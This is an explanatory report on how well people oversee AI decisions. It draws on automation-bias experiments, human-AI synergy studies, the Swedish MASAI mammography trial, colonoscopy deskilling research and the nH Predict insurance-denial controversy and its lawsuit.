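In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the ratings that a panel of three AI agents gave to teaching videos, including some deliberately wrong ones. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, compared with 29% of those that were two points off.

If experts with these rates replaced every AI output they disagreed with, the number of errors in 1,000 decisions would rise from 20 to about 109. Replacing outputs this way would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. In the experiment itself, the experts rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's.

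*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

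Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got unaltered advice and scored 84.9%. The other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

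The real effect of a wrong suggestion was probably larger than that, because the errors affected only half the cases and, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial shows that even trained doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice. But it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors who get occasionally bad AI advice do worse than doctors who get no AI advice.

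Mistakes by AI agents are even harder for people to catch, because they can be hidden in long chains of work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who found which errors while a person and a team of AI agents ran three scientific experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the recorded errors made by the agents working under the team's lead agent. The true shares could be lower, since the record omits errors that nobody noticed.

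But these percentages understate the person's usefulness. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A reviewer who catches one error in eight may still be worth having if the software would have missed that error.

### When people and AI do better together

Earlier sections distinguished error detection from synergy, where people and AI together outperform both people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 to see how often synergy occurs. They expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely performance varies, so they could compare tasks as different as diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews.

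People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated in tasks where participants chose between fixed options, as most reviewers of AI decisions do. Tasks such as writing showed a small gain, which could have been due to chance.

Results depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, people and AI working together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

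Two tasks from a single study illustrate this well, because the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Participants could recognise a wrongly labelled bird, but they had little idea what a fake hotel review looked like, so they couldn't tell which of the AI's answers about reviews to reject.

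Companies often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff, but human review worked worst in these experiments when the AI was better than the reviewers. The experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. Models have improved greatly since then, so more reviewers now check systems that outperform them.

It may help to divide the work so that people do only the parts they are better at. In more than 95% of the human–AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three is far too few to draw a firm conclusion.

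### What has helped reviewers

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. The typical participant had little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer.

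When participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. The pattern is encouraging and plausible, because people can only learn that an explanation is unreliable by finding out when it was wrong. However, the 0.30 estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

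Many workplaces can't give reviewers prompt feedback. A bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. Planted errors could allow faster feedback, because the bank knows the right answer for those files and can tell the loan officer the same day. The evidence for this kind of training is still indirect, since the experiments above used planted errors to measure reviewers, not to teach them. General training looks weaker, as the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still followed bad advice.

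Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's may not improve their final answers. In Green and Chen's experiment, 58 participants said they had formed their own estimate before considering the score, while 79 said they had started from the score and adjusted it. Both groups averaged 0.79. Participants chose their own strategies, so this is only weak evidence against the method.

Independent answers may be more useful if the reviewer doesn't have to reconcile them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and machines made different mistakes. A hospital could collect the two diagnoses separately and send only the disagreements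 to another doctor. This would take more time, because someone would have to diagnose every patient from scratch.

**Showing uncertainty.** In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, telling people how confident the AI was did not make a significant difference on average. A more specific warning worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. Each recommendation they received came with a traffic light and an accuracy rating, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

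A red light directs the doctor's attention to the cases that need it, but only if the other models recognise the error. When researchers insert a wrong diagnosis into good advice, other models may spot it easily, whereas a misconception that all four models share would get a green light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

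In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting risk scores. Some improved performance, but none led participants to rely more on the score when it was more accurate, and none eliminated bias.

**Explanations** made no significant difference on average in the pooled experiments either, though the format may matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a study in which doctors interpreted radiology cases with help from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points over no AI support. GPT-4's standard answer raised it by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Doctors can check each step of an argument against the image, but can do little more than accept or reject a bare conclusion. The higher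 accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that doctors caught more of GPT-4's errors, because a good argument can also help them accept a correct answer.

Reviewers presumably catch more errors when they have more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how many more in a controlled experiment with an AI reviewer. A Claude model checked drafts against company accounts and could look up only a limited number of figures. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The researchers counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. On those assumptions, looking up all nine figures is worthwhile once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. Human reviewers tire and get bored, so their catch rate would probably level off sooner.

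Reviewers also need enough time to check the AI's work. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

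Making corrections easier can also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

### Experiments and real work

Real reviewers encounter errors much less often than most of these participants did. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and half the doctors' cases. With a system that errs 2% of the time, a reviewer sees on average 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, and so has much longer to become complacent. But a loan officer who has used the same system for three years may know its weak spots far better than someone who started using it half an hour ago. Laboratory detection rates could therefore be too high or too low for any particular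 workplace.

Professionals also know more and have more at stake than people recruited through an online marketplace. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but the radiologists' results show that experience can matter a lot within a profession.

Field experiments avoid some of these problems. *Better Together?* (2025) randomly varied whether child protection workers had access to an algorithm's risk score when handling a referral, and compared how many children came to harm. Among children with lower risk scores, the tool reduced racial disparities in harm, whereas Green and Chen's lay participants used a score in ways that widened a racial gap. This difference is a good reason not to assume that results from online volunteers apply to trained staff.

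*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real consultations and found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had its help and those who didn't. This is evidence that doctors weren't just copying the chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of good oversight, since doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

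Predicting accurately is also only part of a reviewer's job. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many public decisions balance risk against other goals, so a better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. A judge might accept a 20% chance of a missed court date because the defendant would lose their job if detained. An experiment that scores only predictions doesn't measure the quality of that judgement.

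People may also want a human decision-maker because someone has to explain a refusal, answer for it and correct it if it is wrong. These reasons support keeping a route of appeal even where routine review doesn't improve accuracy, but they don't justify a review that makes outcomes worse.

Appeals can also give the reviewer new information about the case, which most of these experiments left out. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same facts about each applicant, so the professionals could improve on the AI only by weighing those facts better. A self-employed applicant who appeals to the bank can explain that the four months without income were parental leave. The loan officer then has a fact the system lacked and can improve on its decision without having to weigh the same evidence better.

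## AI in Swedish breast cancer screening

Four screening sites in southwest Sweden reorganised radiologists' work around an AI system, whereas most of the reviewers in the experiments above checked work that an AI system had already done. Researchers followed the screened women for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed, as a measure of harm.

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists normally read each examination, because one may see what the other overlooks. They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. The work is repetitive, and most images show no sign of cancer. In Germany, which also uses two readers, radiologists interpret hundreds of these images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world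 implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Ordinary reading in the Swedish trial found one cancer for every 200 women. Breast radiologists are also in short supply, so a method that needs fewer of them is attractive even if it finds no more cancers.

### How the trial divided the work

The trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used a program called Transpara, which gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the score determined the number of readers and what they saw:

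| AI score | Readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| Riskiest 1% or so, within score 10 | Two | The same, plus a flag and an instruction to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten had a single reader. But at least one radiologist read every examination, and only radiologists could decide to recall a woman. Despite the instruction, they recalled just 38.9% of the 655 women in the riskiest group, setting aside the AI's strongest warning about 400 times.

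The researchers hid the marks until a radiologist had nearly finished reading, so that the radiologist had to search the whole image first. They showed the score from the start because they hoped it would create a "beneficial bias", making readers more alert when it was high and slower to recall healthy women when it was low.

This is risky because wrong suggestions badly misled even very experienced radiologists in the laboratory, and a reader who sees a score of 2 may relax even though nobody else will look at the image. The AI group had fewer invasive lobular cancers detected than the comparison group (31 against 40). That difference could easily be chance, but it is worth watching because these cancers can be subtle on a mammogram, so a less attentive reader might miss them.

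The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, so two radiologists read each of them in the usual way, without AI. The clinics could do this easily because their radiologists were still reading this way every week for the comparison group.

### What the researchers measured

A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary reading after the clinic had taken their images. Only 172 women declined to take part. Before each session, the sixteen radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations they would read. The same radiologists therefore read for both groups, so neither group could end up with all the best readers.

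Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled one, or within two years of the last. With the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues, they give this picture:

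| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers with nearly the same number of false alarms. It also needed 44% fewer readings, a reduction the researchers first reported in 2023 in an interim analysis of 80,033 women. Radiologists' time could fall by less than 44%, because the trial counted readings, and a radiologist who has to look at an image twice, first without marks and then with them, may take longer over each one.

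The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. It is fairly reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* therefore considers the increase a real benefit. However, the lowest-grade invasive cancers increased most (100 against 67). The next screening round will be a better test, because if AI leads to earlier diagnosis, the AI group should then have fewer advanced cancers.

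### What a non-inferiority test can establish

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore didn't establish the news site ecancer's claim that AI-supported mammography "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

The researchers designed the trial as a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin here was 20%, so the whole range of plausible results had to lie below a 20% increase. The range ended at 18%, so the new arrangement passed narrowly, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

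Passing this test shows that any increase in missed cancers is probably smaller than the researchers had decided to tolerate, not that the two methods are equally good or that the new one is better. The margin is therefore partly a value judgement. At the trial's rate under standard screening, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, which someone has to weigh against tens of thousands of saved readings. The statistically significant increase in the share of cancers found at screening is separate evidence in AI's favour.

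MASAI tested the whole arrangement at once, so nobody can tell from it how much of the result came from the risk scores, the hidden marks, the second reader for high scores or the skill of these sixteen people. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that already recalled few women.

### How screening programmes have used the results

Some Swedish regions were already planning to introduce AI-supported mammography before the trial reported its main outcome, the count of interval cancers. In slides from May 2025 for a Swedish breast cancer association, Sjödin (2025) lists Skåne, Värmland and Halland among these regions. By then the trial had shown higher detection and a lower reading workload, but the interval cancer count was still eight months away.

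Norway has been more cautious. The national screening programme is running its own trial, which had recruited about 57,000 of a planned 140,000 women by December 2025, according to slides from the country's public health institute (FHI, 2025). The institute was still discussing how fast to introduce AI and what monitoring, evaluation and quality assurance it would need.

In November 2026, England began a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports. Its design differs from MASAI's. Faisal (2026), in *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*, explains that the AI will act as the second reader, so that most images need only one specialist. MASAI's results don't automatically apply to that arrangement. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening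 Mammography* makes a similar point about three prospective studies that used AI in different ways, and advises readers not to use the average it calculates. Detection rose by 29% in MASAI, by 14% in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each image, and by only 4% in a study where AI replaced one of two radiologists.

Ireland's health service is also exploring AI, partly because of a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026). However, radiographers take the images, while MASAI saved time for the radiologists who read them.

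Denmark already has results from routine use of AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 examinations, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading workload fell by a third. A programme can track these figures monthly, but interval cancers are few and take two years to appear. A region that screens 50,000 women a year would expect about 88, give or take 18 by chance, so a 20% increase could easily go unnoticed in one year's figures. Regions would have to pool their data to detect it.

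Programmes also need to watch for software updates. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a model on Norwegian mammograms and found that the newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. That is an improvement, but where the top score decides which mammograms a second radiologist reads, an update changes how radiologists are allocated without anyone deciding to change it. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, so a clinic that installs a later version can't assume that the trial's figures still apply.

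### What other workplaces could copy

The comparison group would be the easiest feature to copy. An insurer could send a random half of its claims through the old process for three months, have the same staff work on both halves, and then investigate a sample from each. The hidden marks are also easy to copy in any software that can delay showing its answer. So is the rule that the AI's score determines how much human attention a case gets, while people make the decision.

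It is much easier to find out who was right in breast cancer screening than in lending. A missed cancer is usually discovered later, and Sweden's cancer registries record it whichever clinic made the diagnosis. A wrongly refused loan leaves no such record. The screening task was also unusually narrow. Radiologists looked at images of the same kind and decided whether to recall the patient, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience of doing so. Someone supervising an AI office assistant that both writes emails and edits budgets has no comparable routine.

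The Swedish clinics went from two readers to one for most women, so a person still examined every image. An organisation that already has only one reviewer per case would have to leave some cases with no human reviewer to get the same 44% reduction in workload, and MASAI provides no evidence that this is safe.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The MASAI radiologists had learned to read mammograms long before they had AI. But a Polish study of colonoscopy raised the possibility that even experienced doctors can quickly lose some of their skill after they start using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can outline suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

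Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before its introduction.

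The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the outlines search less actively without them. But other explanations are possible:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, and the patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.
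- The centres with the highest rates beforehand fell furthest. This can happen by chance alone, because an unusually good three months will tend to be followed by a more ordinary three.
- The study had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Busier doctors may simply have hurried.
- The rate fell by 15.1 percentage points among the five women and 2.9 among the 14 men, for no obvious reason. With so few doctors, a handful of them can produce most of an effect.

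Later evidence has mostly not confirmed the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, and showed no significant change from their starting level after it was removed.

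The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because the two measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Both results would fit a dip in detection that lasts only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI. The Norwegian figures are also compatible with a fall in experienced doctors' detection rate from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation, since half the examination rooms had AI and half didn't. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years, though ordinary learning in that time could have masked a loss.

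The evidence for deskilling in medicine is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it in only one study, and the Polish researchers say they designed their study to generate hypotheses. Deskilling is still worth checking for, because the checks take little effort and discovering it late could have serious consequences.

If the Polish effect is real, it also complicates trials of AI. Over the same three months, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but only because the unaided rate had dropped. MASAI could have the same flaw, since its radiologists alternated between the two groups. It shows no sign of a large decline in unaided detection, as ordinary reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women and 5.0 over the whole trial. A drop in the first few weeks wouldn't show up in those figures.

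### How a standard could protect skill

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence, but includes no test of whether they keep it. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They don't think every loss of skill is harmful. A doctor who spends less effort spotting growths may spend more on cleaning and exposing the bowel wall, and that may be a good exchange as long as somebody can still spot growths when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

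A standard would first have to require hospitals to measure doctors' performance before introducing AI. The Polish researchers could detect a change only because the centres had records from the previous three months. Some hospitals already collect this data. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a Stanford programme that monitors each doctor's detection rate and inspection time and helps those with low rates improve. Zhou's unit also tried AI for three months, found no significant benefit and stopped using it, which avoids the problem.

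The measurements must include enough examinations to distinguish a real decline from chance. A doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could easily score anywhere from 19% to 37% in 100 unaided colonoscopies, so a yearly test of that size would miss a fall like the Polish one. A hospital needs roughly 800 examinations before and 800 after to detect it reliably, which is feasible for a department but rarely for one doctor. The standard should also specify a response when the rate falls, such as more unaided practice or a second doctor.

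If the AI works, radiologists who practise without it on real patients will miss some cancers it would have helped them find. On MASAI's figures, reading 5,000 women's mammograms the ordinary way would miss about seven cancers that reading with AI would find. Radiologists could instead practise on old mammograms with known outcomes, chosen to include far more cancers than the handful that turn up in a normal week. Practice matters more as AI reduces the number of examinations they read. A radiologist who used to read 6,000 a year will read about 3,400 if the reduction is spread evenly, and will less often have a colleague's second opinion to learn from.

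Another method could use MASAI's hidden marks. If the software saved each radiologist's judgement just before the marks appeared, the clinic would have a continuous record of nearly unaided reading, and every woman would still get the benefit of the AI. The record would be imperfect because the radiologist would already have seen the risk score. People may also search less carefully when they know help is coming, an effect that Budzyń and colleagues note from an earlier mammography experiment. The clinic could measure that effect by holding occasional sessions with old images and no AI.

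## A length-of-stay algorithm in American health insurance

Radiologists in the Swedish trial were free to reject the AI's strongest warnings, and did so about 400 times. People also make the final decisions at naviHealth, an American company that reviews how long insurers should pay for nursing care. But some of its staff have told reporters that they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with its software. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, denies this.

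The patients have Medicare Advantage, private insurance that provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. A patient who breaks a hip may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for therapy. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can give, so someone has to keep deciding whether the patient still needs that care.

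### From estimate to denial

naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date, according to The Hospitalist. The fullest account of how staff use it is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from managers. Suppose an 84-year-old woman who lives alone has broken her hip, and the tool estimates 17 days:

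| Step | Who acts | Role of nH Predict, by UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a place | A reviewer, such as a nurse or therapist, approves it or refers it to a medical director | None since May 2023; before that, reviewers ran a report with each referral |
| Start of the stay | A care coordinator plans her discharge and sets a date to review her progress | Helps to set the date |
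| Review | The coordinator collects her records, then extends the stay or refers the case | The estimate has helped to set the timing |
| Decision | A medical director, who is a physician, continues or ends coverage | None |
| Notice and appeal | The facility gives her a notice, and she can appeal | None |

About 2,000 reviewers and coordinators can approve care, but only the 122 or so medical directors can deny it. UnitedHealth says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict.

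Requiring a physician for every denial is a real safeguard. But the usual way to disagree with a short estimate is to approve more days, and that is the coordinator's job. Coordinators' freedom to approve more days therefore matters as much as physicians' freedom in deciding denials.

The algorithm predicts how long the patient will stay, based on similar patients, while Medicare's test is whether she still needs daily skilled care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told the health news site STAT in an interview quoted by Futurism that length of stay is not "some biological variable", because people also leave when their money or insurance runs out. The predictions of a model trained on past stays therefore reflect those financial limits as well as medical need.

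### The targets that STAT reported

In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT began publishing an investigation based on company documents, patients' records and staff accounts. The documents showed that in 2022 naviHealth told case managers (apparently the staff UnitedHealth calls care coordinators) to keep nursing home stays within 3% of their projected length. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database.

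If the 1% target applied to each patient, a case manager could extend a 17-day stay by only about four hours. STAT called it an "overall target" in its summary for the Online Journalism Awards, which suggests an average across many patients. A case manager with 20 patients and an average estimate of 17 days has 340 projected days. The 3% target allows about ten more days in total, and the 1% target about three and a half. If the woman with the broken hip needs another week, that is about twice the 1% margin, and other patients have to leave before their estimated dates for the case manager to meet the target.

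Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. Her case alone therefore can't show what happened to people who only missed the target.

When staff argued that a patient needed more time, medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' (2024) account of the series. Ross and Herman also obtained the records of a patient named Walter. Two days before her denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days and asserted that she had recovered too well to meet Medicare's criteria. This fits poorly with UnitedHealth's statement that directors don't rely on the tool, although the director also gave a clinical reason and Walter's insurer was another naviHealth client, Security Health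 Plan.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide, and a naviHealth spokesperson said the company didn't use it to make coverage decisions. That could be true even if STAT is right about the targets. A physician can sign every denial while the estimate influences when staff review a patient and what consequences they face for granting more time.

### What the Senate found

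*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to the American Hospital Association's (2024) summary, from 2019 to 2022 all three refused prior authorisation (approval before care begins) far more often for post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay, than for other care. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose every year while it was automating the process (Axios, 2024).

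Citing the Senate report, the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth say the company's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022 (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, 2026).

This is good evidence that denials increased, but weaker evidence that nH Predict caused the increase. UnitedHealth points out that the investigators also looked at other tools, including one that approves requests automatically, and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. The Senate's figures also concern requests made before admission, whereas the targets that STAT reported applied to patients already in a facility. The tool did play some part before admission, since reviewers ran its report when they referred a request. But the denial rates don't measure how closely case managers followed its estimates.

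### The lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that the length-of-stay algorithm, nH Predict, dictated coverage decisions and that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations.

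In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains that state claims may survive if they don't interfere with Medicare's own standards. The two remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, rest on plan documents in which UnitedHealth promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether people really made the decision, not whether Lokken needed a twentieth day of care. European courts face a similar question when a lender follows a credit score.

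The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for plans that promised human review (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

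The latest filing listed by Georgetown Law is a scheduling order of 18 September 2026. By then the two sides were still preparing evidence, and the court had neither certified a class nor ruled on whether nH Predict decides coverage. The main claims stand as follows:

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| naviHealth set targets of 3% and then 1% | Company documents | STAT reported it; no court has ruled on it |
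| Staff could not depart from the estimate | Employees and the plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it |
| UnitedHealthcare's refusals of post-acute care rose | Insurers' documents | Finding by Senate majority staff |
| nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement | The plaintiffs | Allegation; UnitedHealth denies it |
| Physicians made every denial without relying on the tool | UnitedHealth and its managers | The court has not yet tested it |
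| Patients won about 90% of appeals | The plaintiffs | Allegation; UnitedHealth denies it |

The plaintiffs stress how similar their cases are. In ten of their stays, coverage ended after roughly 8 to 19 days, but these numbers show little without the algorithm's estimates for each stay. The plaintiffs would have strong evidence if coverage always ended within a day of the estimate, but a much weaker case if it ran a week over in several stays.

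### Why 90% of appeals is not an error rate

Many posts and articles have reported that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure Potter traces to the lawsuit. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which patients would win 18. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980 denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. In general, if a share *a* of patients appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeed, the error rate lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

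The error rate for denials is easier to estimate when more people appeal. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and that over 80% of the appeals succeeded. The error rate for those denials could then be anywhere from about 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The range is still very wide, but its lower end represents some 300,000 denials that were overturned on appeal.

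Even this assumes that every reversal corrects a mistake, when sometimes the facility has sent a missing record or the patient has got worse since the denial. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate higher than the error rate. But a confused patient with no relatives nearby may have a strong case and never appeal, especially since the notice can arrive just two days before coverage ends.

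Reviewing a random sample of denials, most of them never appealed, would give a real error rate. Independent physicians could read 400 files as they stood on the day of the denial and apply Medicare's criteria, without seeing the estimate or the outcome. If they judged 120 denials wrong, the error rate would be 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. They should read some approvals too, because an insurer can also err by paying for care that a patient no longer needs.

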